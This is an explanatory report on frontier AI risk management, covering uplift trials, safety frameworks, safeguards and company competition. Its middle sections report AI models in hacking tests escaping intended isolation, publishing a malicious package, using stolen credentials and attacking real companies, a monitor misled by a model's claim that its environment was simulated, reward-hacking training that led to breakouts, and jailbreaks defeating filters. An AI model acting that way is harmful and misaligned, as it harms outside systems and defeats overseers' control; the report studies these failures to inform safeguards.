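The second weakness is that tests become less informative as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. It examined 60 widely used benchmarks, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that nearly half showed signs of saturation. Building and checking new tests takes so much time and money that it is hard to keep up with the models. A saturated test can still trigger a warning, since every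 new model will exceed the threshold, but it can't show which of those models has reached the next, stricter threshold. The best models already score near the maximum on a set of written questions that OpenAI used about planning a biological attack.

The third weakness, and the most serious for biology, is that a high score shows what a model knows, while the danger depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code with either AI or an ordinary internet connection. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent.

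The result was quite different when novices had to do physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. Their tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

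AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and those with AI got further on almost every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company that had promised to act if a model doubled novices' success could not have determined from this trial whether the model had done so.

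The two studies also measured different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. An attack has several stages, and advice helps more with some than with others. If novices would succeed at planning half the time without help, perfect help with planning can at most double their overall chance of success. The later stages require materials and practical skill, which a chatbot can supply less easily. Anterola and colleagues caution that laboratory automation is eroding these barriers.

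A numerical trigger is also less precise than it looks when the trials are small. In Anthropic's expert trials, the measured uplift on laboratory protocols was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just short of a threshold of 2. Opus 4.6 then did slightly worse than Opus 4.5. With few participants and no published confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether 1.97 was truly below 2 or whether the later drop was noise. The result can depend as much on the trial as on the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, which is above the threshold that the same model fell short of on the laboratory protocols. Both ratios may be correct for the tasks they measured.

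Companies face the same problem with current models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the company says the result was not statistically significant. Reflection still used the trial as one input to its risk assessment.

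The choice of comparison also matters. Reflection compared Beam with a rival's model, which is reasonable if attackers can already use the rival's. But Koessler and colleagues point out that with such comparisons, each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In the invented example, ten successive models could each add just under 0.001 attacks a year compared with the one before. Together they would nearly double the original risk of 0.01, even though every company had respected the limit. A threshold therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

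### How much evidence should come before a binding rule?

In September 2024, while California was debating an AI safety bill, seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and Arora, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk. They warned that a major law written without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good. They objected, for example, that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds that the EU and the US government had chosen. They wanted studies of how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

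*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the opposing case that demanding evidence first can delay protection. In biology, for example, the most convincing evidence that AI helps people carry out attacks would be a series of such attacks, which the rules are meant to prevent. Trials are a much better source of evidence, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time companies had released stronger models. A government that waited for a clear result on each generation of models would always act after newer ones had been released.

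A high standard of proof also discourages companies from testing their models. They control access to those models and much of the data on how people use them. If only proven dangers lead to restrictions, a company that tests less will face fewer restrictions.

Bommasani and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this. They support actively gathering the missing evidence through transparency requirements, reports of harm after release and an early-warning system. They also propose a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. This is an if-then commitment for governments, and they recommend it for the same reason, that people can agree on the response without agreeing on how likely the condition is.

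There is still no agreement on what to do when tests are inconclusive, as they often are in biology. An if-then commitment should settle this in advance by stating whether a company must act only once someone has shown that its model is over the threshold, or must act unless it can show that the model is below it. Some companies have already taken the second approach. Anthropic applied its stricter biological and chemical protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that it was.

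The second version gives companies a reason to improve their tests, since a better test could free a harmless model from restrictions. Its drawback is false alarms. Biologists, for example, might lose access to a useful model because nobody could prove it was safe. False alarms are acceptable when they lead to an extra round of testing or closer monitoring, but much harder to justify when they halt development for a long time. A government could therefore place the burden of proof on the company for the lighter precautions, and require stronger evidence of danger before imposing the most burdensome ones.

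## Do the safeguards exist, and how well do they work?

An if-then commitment is only as good as the promised protections, which must work by the time a model reaches the threshold.

Some safeguards already exist. Cutting a test environment off from the internet and limiting who can open a file are old computer security techniques that work reliably when applied properly. Filters that block dangerous requests are useful, but determined people get past them. Nobody yet knows how to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model that anyone can download, or how to train a model that reliably behaves well when every other protection has failed.

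### Isolation works if someone checks it

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests with it, had noticed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

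Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six of the runs (about one in 23,500). It later found a fourth incident in runs that its first search had missed. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.

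Spot checks would probably have missed all six bad runs. If Anthropic had read a random 1 percent of the runs, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of picking at least one of the bad ones (1 − 0.99⁶).

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is plausible, since a model with no outside connection has to break out of its environment before it can attack anyone. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what is off limits, and to run a monitor that can end the exercise. Partners should also check that each exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task often starts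 looking for a solution outside the exercise.

### Protecting weights depends on who wants them

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels, each named for the attackers it should be able to stop. It also gives rough, illustrative estimates of what those attackers could spend.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
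| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking units on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A company can reach the lower security levels with techniques that banks already use. RAND wrote that reaching the top level, which protects weights from the most capable attackers, would take significantly more investment over the coming years.

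Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026 and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Among other changes, it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Blocking traffic helps because weights are very large files. As a made-up example, if a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and a thief could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 200 days, giving the company a long time to notice.

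These measures are sensible, but listing them does not establish a security level. Outside reviewers judged both Anthropic and OpenAI highly vulnerable to state hackers, according to press reports in December 2026. If the reviewers were right, neither company had reached the fourth level.

### Filters catch a lot and miss some

An input filter checks what a user asks for, and an output filter checks what the model replies. When a model works as an agent, a monitor can also check each action before the computer carries it out. Anthropic's public models come with protections like these. The models in the July incidents ran without them, because testers can't measure a model's hacking ability if it is blocked from hacking.

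Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had investigated in depth. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in the autonomous mode of its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that afterwards reads a model's written reasoning caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the three. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. Three incidents are a very small test, however, and Anthropic built some of these monitors after it knew what they had to catch.

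The miss matters because companies hope to build a strong defence from several imperfect layers. Suppose a model tries something harmful in 30 percent of risky situations and a monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, only 3 percent of those situations end in harm. But Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the same mistaken reasoning leads a model to act and a monitor to allow it, the monitor adds much less protection than it would if the failures were unrelated.

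Filters also have to withstand deliberate attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Developers have still made attacks much more laborious, according to the Singapore Consensus. This helps even when a filter eventually fails, because each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attacker's account and close it.

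### Taking dangerous knowledge out of a model

External filters do little for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters, so the protection has to be in the model itself.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Singapore Consensus describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. Teaching this model the material afterwards was more than ten times harder than teaching it to models safeguarded after training. This is the most promising result for open-weight models so far. But Ziosi and colleagues report that data filtering seems to work for complex subjects such as science and not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is also expensive and prone to error, particularly across many languages,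 and it can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

The other approach, unlearning, is meant to suppress a specific ability after training. It works in most ordinary use, but people who set out to recover the ability can do so. The best methods that outside testers have examined withstood only several hundred steps of retraining, each a small adjustment to the weights, which is a tiny amount of work compared with training the model. Experts told Uuk and colleagues in 2024 that unlearning was not robust enough, and that remains true two years later.

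### Good behaviour as the last layer

Anthropic writes that Claude should behave appropriately when the other layers fail. To see how close its models come to this, it simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent, which is an improvement but still too high to rely on. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might do better or worse in a real one.

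Anthropic could not find a single cause of the behaviour. It suspects that training tasks that reward cheating are part of the problem, and it tested this by training a model on 80 flawed tasks. Anthropic found that in simulations this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. So cleaning up training tasks probably helps, but it is hard to do thoroughly. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks.

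Switching off a model that will not stop by itself is easy, but somebody must first notice that it has gone wrong. The July runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and nobody intervened. Anthropic's new monitor is meant to block a suspicious action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. It has to act early because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. Once fifteen systems had installed the malicious package, shutting down Mythos 5 would not have removed it from any of them.

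### Ten principles for AI agents

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing the risks these agents pose and notes that practice is much further along on some than on others. It doesn't grade progress on each one, but its descriptions suggest roughly the following.

| Principle | What it asks for | State of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent can reach only what its current task requires | Well developed; leading companies already isolate agents |
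| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom | Cloud companies offer it; use is uneven |
| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what an agent did | Good for a single agent, harder across organisations |
| Validated deployment | Developers test an agent for the setting it will work in | Test methods still developing |
| Adversarial resilience | An agent withstands deliberate attacks | Tools exist, but new attacks can beat tested defences |
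| Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents don't set off chains of failures | Mostly research |
| Runtime assurance | An agent keeps behaving as it did when approved | Early products |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop and reverse an agent's actions | Stopping is common, reversing much less so |
| Legibility | People can understand why an agent acted | Widely required, but an agent's stated reasons can be wrong |
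| Human oversight | People make the decision at set points | Approval steps exist, but people tire and stop reading |

The better-developed principles mostly come from older security engineering, where engineers had decades to work out how to restrict access and keep logs. The less developed ones deal with problems that are new with AI agents, such as their unpredictability and their effects on one another.

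Much of the evidence in the companion report comes from companies' own descriptions of their products, which are good evidence that a practice exists but weaker evidence that it works. The ten principles also deal with agents that malfunction, are misused or are taken over. The companion report leaves out agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals.

### Where experts lack an agreed method

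Ziosi and colleagues listed unsolved problems at each stage of risk management and sorted them into three types: those where researchers have not agreed on the science, those where AI does not fit the methods that other industries use, and those where people know what to do but don't do it consistently.

Their chapter on reducing risk lists nine open problems. Two are of the first type: how to make unlearning last and how to steer a model's behaviour reliably while it is running. Five are of the second type, and two, on documentation and incident reporting, are of the third.

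Safety engineers in industries such as nuclear power rank designing out a hazard above guarding against it, and guarding against it above warning people about it, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. Filtering training data works for some dangerous abilities and not for others, and developers can't reliably tell in advance which ones. Because filtering looks like designing out the hazard, an engineer who follows the usual ranking would put it first, and may therefore rely on it where it doesn't work.

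Developers also have no agreed way to decide how much a failed attack in a robustness test should count in favour of releasing a model.

These counts are only a rough guide. The researchers left out security, including the protection of model weights. They also warn that a short list of problems may mean that people understand an area too poorly to describe its problems.

### Could existing methods have prevented the incidents?

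The Singapore Consensus says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This can be true even if only two of those nine problems are failures to apply known methods, because an incident needs only one weak point, and that may well be a simple step nobody took. The Singapore Consensus does not give a number of incidents, however, so it is hard to judge how many it means.

Three sets of events from summer 2026 make a useful check, because in all of them AI models reached real systems during tests.

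- **Anthropic's tests with Irregular.** The plan called for isolation, but nobody made sure of it. The technique was available and went unapplied.
- **OpenAI's test.** OpenAI had sealed the environment, and its models escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about. The company had applied the technique, and it failed.
- **The UK AI Security Institute's test.** The testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so isolation was never part of the plan. They needed a dependable way to let a model use the internet and stop it from doing harm there. Anthropic now decides with its partners, for each such test, whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes out of bounds, which suggests that there is no standard method yet.

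Only the first clearly supports the Singapore finding. Even in that case, isolation would have prevented the damage without correcting the model's recklessness, which Anthropic had not detected in its checks before release. Hindsight also makes prevention look easier than it was, because a test environment has a great many settings and people learned which one was wrong only afterward.

The remedy for a failure depends on whether a technique to prevent it exists. If companies aren't using an existing technique, a government can require it and send someone to check, but the same requirement may be impossible to meet when the technique is missing. For example, it is reasonable today to require that every AI hacking test run in an environment whose isolation someone has verified, with an exception for tests that need the internet. But requiring that open-weight models contain no recoverable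 knowledge of biological weapons would amount to banning the release of any model that has already learned it. A government that wants such a ban should say so openly.

### Who makes sure that it happens?

Companies could try changing how they organise work so that they use the techniques they already have. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several such changes on teams of AI agents.

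In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

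The researchers compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager agent that divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a team of agents will behave like the single agent it tested.

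Several obvious remedies did not reliably help on the sepsis task. A group chat partly helped with two of the models. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either.

The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and also named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This combination brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. A safety lead alone worked well with three of the five models, while the specification alone gave a modest and inconsistent improvement.

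In the records of the runs, agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did notice, which may explain why teams did worse. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled statistically for those three behaviours, the single agent's advantage over a team shrank by 84 percent and the improvement from a safety lead by 76 percent. The improvement from the specification shrank by only 6 percent, so the specification probably worked in another way, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

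The experiment has clear limits. All the models were Claude models, and another Claude model judged the records. On the news task, these behaviours explained the gap less well, and the combined remedy only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The benchmark for success was what a single agent would do, which is not necessarily safe. Because the two goals conflicted, catching more cases meant spending more money.

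Still, both changes take only a few lines of instructions, plus whatever extra computing the agents then use, so a company can easily try them. This experiment can't show whether the same changes would help human teams. But two companies could have checked whether the July test environments were online, and neither did. The published accounts don't establish that each was relying on the other. Either way, requiring a named person to confirm the isolation before every run would have taken very little effort.

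## What will a company do when its rivals do not?

Asking a named person to confirm that a test environment is offline takes almost no effort, so a company can do this whatever its competitors do. Holding back a finished model for three months is much harder, because customers may leave for a rival and the rival may use the time to pull ahead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

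### Why two companies can both skip a precaution they both want

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to take a costly precaution. The invented numbers in the table show how well one of them does overall, counting its profits and its share of any harm.

| | The rival takes the precaution | The rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| The company takes it | 8 | 4 |
| The company skips it | 10 | 6 |

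If the rival takes the precaution, the company gets 10 by skipping it and 8 by taking it. If the rival skips it, the company gets 6 by skipping it too and 4 by taking it. Skipping is better by 2 in both cases, so the company doesn't have to guess what its rival will do. The rival faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both skip the precaution and get 6 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had taken it.

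Now suppose a government imposes a penalty of 3 for skipping the precaution. A company then gets more by taking the precaution than by skipping it, 8 rather than 7 if its rival also takes it and 4 rather than 3 if its rival skips. Both companies take it, both get 8, and neither pays the penalty. The penalty has to be greater than 2, which is what a company gains by skipping. With a penalty of 1, a company would still get more by skipping, 9 rather than 8 or 5 rather than 4. Since a large enough penalty moves both companies from 6 to 8, a company can sincerely want its industry regulated and still refuse to take the precaution before the regulation arrives.

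A conditional promise could also work. If one company promises to take the precaution only if its rival does, the rival gets 8 by taking the precaution and 6 by not taking it. But the rival has to trust the promise, because the first company could still get 10 by breaking it. Each company also has to be able to see what the other is doing.

Real companies make such choices repeatedly, and some precautions attract customers or staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that this can start a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example, this would be a reward for taking the precaution, and a reward greater than 2 works as well as a penalty.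 Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy. It is less plausible that applicants' preferences would make up for months of delay.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a joint set of promises at a summit in Seoul, and several others signed later. The promises were voluntary, like those made to the White House in 2023, but they committed each company to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not do so, and this promise did not depend on what rivals did.

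Anyone could check whether a framework existed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one and six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published anything.

The researchers, all from the nonprofit SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which three of the researchers co-wrote. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, scored lowest,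 at 8 percent.

Low scores are unsurprising when young companies face standards that other industries took decades to develop. But a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. This is evidence that better frameworks are feasible, because at least one company published each of those commitments. A company that calls one of them impractical has to explain why a competitor could make it.

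The figure does not show that one company could manage all of those commitments at once. Suppose one company scores 80 on security and 0 on audits, while another scores 0 and 60. Taking the best score in each area gives an average of 70, but neither company has committed to both security and audits, and each may have promised only what was easy for it. Amazon, for example, had the best score for describing its security measures, and its cloud business needs strong security anyway. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in AI capability. A company whose models are not very dangerous can promise a lot and may never have to act on those promises.

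The scores also measure promises rather than conduct. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where companies usually publish them. Conversely, a careful company with a short framework would score badly. The researchers also did not judge the quality of the promises, so a company could earn points for a threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model.

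Competition can't explain all the gaps. They are widest in governance, where a company that copied the best commitments would score 75 percent, while the median score is 20 percent. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90 percent for policies that let staff report breaches safely, while most of the others scored 10 percent or less. Such a policy would hardly slow a company down, so rivals' behaviour is a poor excuse for lacking one. In risk analysis, even the best commitments combined would score only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet, which fits the difficulty of measuring danger.

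### Promises that leave the choice open

A company that is willing to be careful if its rivals are will want to know what the rivals' frameworks require. The frameworks often contain no firm commitment to the most costly actions. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when writing about pausing. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI committed more firmly to halting development if a model reached its highest threshold without adequate safeguards, but its leadership makes the final decisions and can accept any remaining risk.

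Risk tolerances are the weakest part of many frameworks. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining one. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that number, nobody can show that OpenAI has taken too great a risk by its own standards. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

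Companies can also rewrite a framework, and two did so while the researchers were scoring them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. The August version also left out the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI may have removed the thresholds because it thought they were badly chosen or because it didn't want to act on them, but outsiders can't tell which without an explanation.

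The second version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The third version dropped the example and the dates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Both changes make it harder to tell if Google DeepMind becomes less careful, though neither proves that it has.

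### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its if-then commitments required stricter sets of protections, known as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for more capable models. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its protections weren't ready.

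Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of its earlier commitments moved from the first list to the second.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No general promise; Anthropic commits to delays only in certain competitive situations |
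| Stopping state hackers from stealing weights | A future requirement for Anthropic, never clearly defined | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument"; Anthropic itself promises to pursue safety goals and report on them |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |

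Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise of two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's view of the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. If the main justification is that competitors' models already pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

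The goals have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met one almost three months early by building an automated system meant to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. The goal was concrete and difficult and had a deadline, though Anthropic both chose it and judged whether it had been met.

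The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases, depending on its rivals' progress and protections. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), limits these commitments to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a rival has shown that a better protection is affordable, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

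Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors resembles the conditional promise in the two-company example and has the same weakness. Anthropic admits that it will often not know which situation it is in. A single careless competitor with a highly capable model would also release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it often could not tell from tests whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the protections needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited RAND's view that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

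The policy also argues that if Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This claim is about the world's safety as well as Anthropic's profits, so it needs more support than the two-company example can give. It is true only if Anthropic's work at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its participation in the race adds, which Anthropic has a strong interest in believing. Its rivals can make the same argument, and if every company does, none will take the precaution.

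Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the reasoning at greater length. Williams and Freund summarise his explanation in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Karnofsky argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. He also stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken, and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

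The timing of Anthropic's policy change illustrates the point about incentives. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as a model reached it. In its favour, Anthropic publicly explained the change at length, and it had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by such models without waiting for one to cross the original threshold.

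Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They point out that the promise to pause had never been unconditional. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They think Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and that it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

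They also describe what was lost with the promise to pause. Breaking that promise would have brought public scrutiny, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and justifies going ahead will attract much less. A pause would also have been a believable warning to governments because it is costly. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Some people feel misled because Anthropic let them believe the promise was binding.

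The change in the default may matter most. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is common, the strong protections would have stayed in place under the old policy, but the new one doesn't require them.

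Williams and Freund's most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else. For example, it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic would lose little by making such promises, even if no rival copied them. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation to solve it.

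Anthropic has updated the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see each report in full, saying that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. At least 200 employees must now see the full report, and the rest still receive a lightly edited version.

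The July update, version 3.4, also narrowed the meaning of "highly capable". Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors offset this and overall progress stays steady. The change matters because the promises to delay and the only automatic requirement for outside review both depend on that threshold, and Anthropic decides when a model has reached it. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

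### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also lets the company lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

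Google DeepMind added such a clause to its third framework, published in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues describe the clause as allowing the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. They found no method for making that comparison.

OpenAI's clause is the better of the two because outsiders would know when the company used it. But it only keeps OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 90 percent. OpenAI could lower its rate to 91 percent if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. If the competitor then fell to 80 percent, OpenAI could drop to 81. Anthropic's older clause had a similar effect. Meta's framework went further in one respect, since its threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely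 enable" a catastrophe, so a second model with the same ability might not count.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, has defended some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable worry, and the company that gets 4 in the example is in that position. But a clause that lets a company match careless rivals only protects it from that loss and does not help both companies get 8.

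### What precautions have cost so far

The strength of the pressure depends on what precautions cost, and companies have published few figures. Anthropic said it had introduced its ASL-3 protections alone and "at reasonable costs", without giving an amount. Its researchers reported in early 2025 that an early version of the filters among those protections added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run a model and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of users' requests. A company would notice that expense but could clearly survive it.

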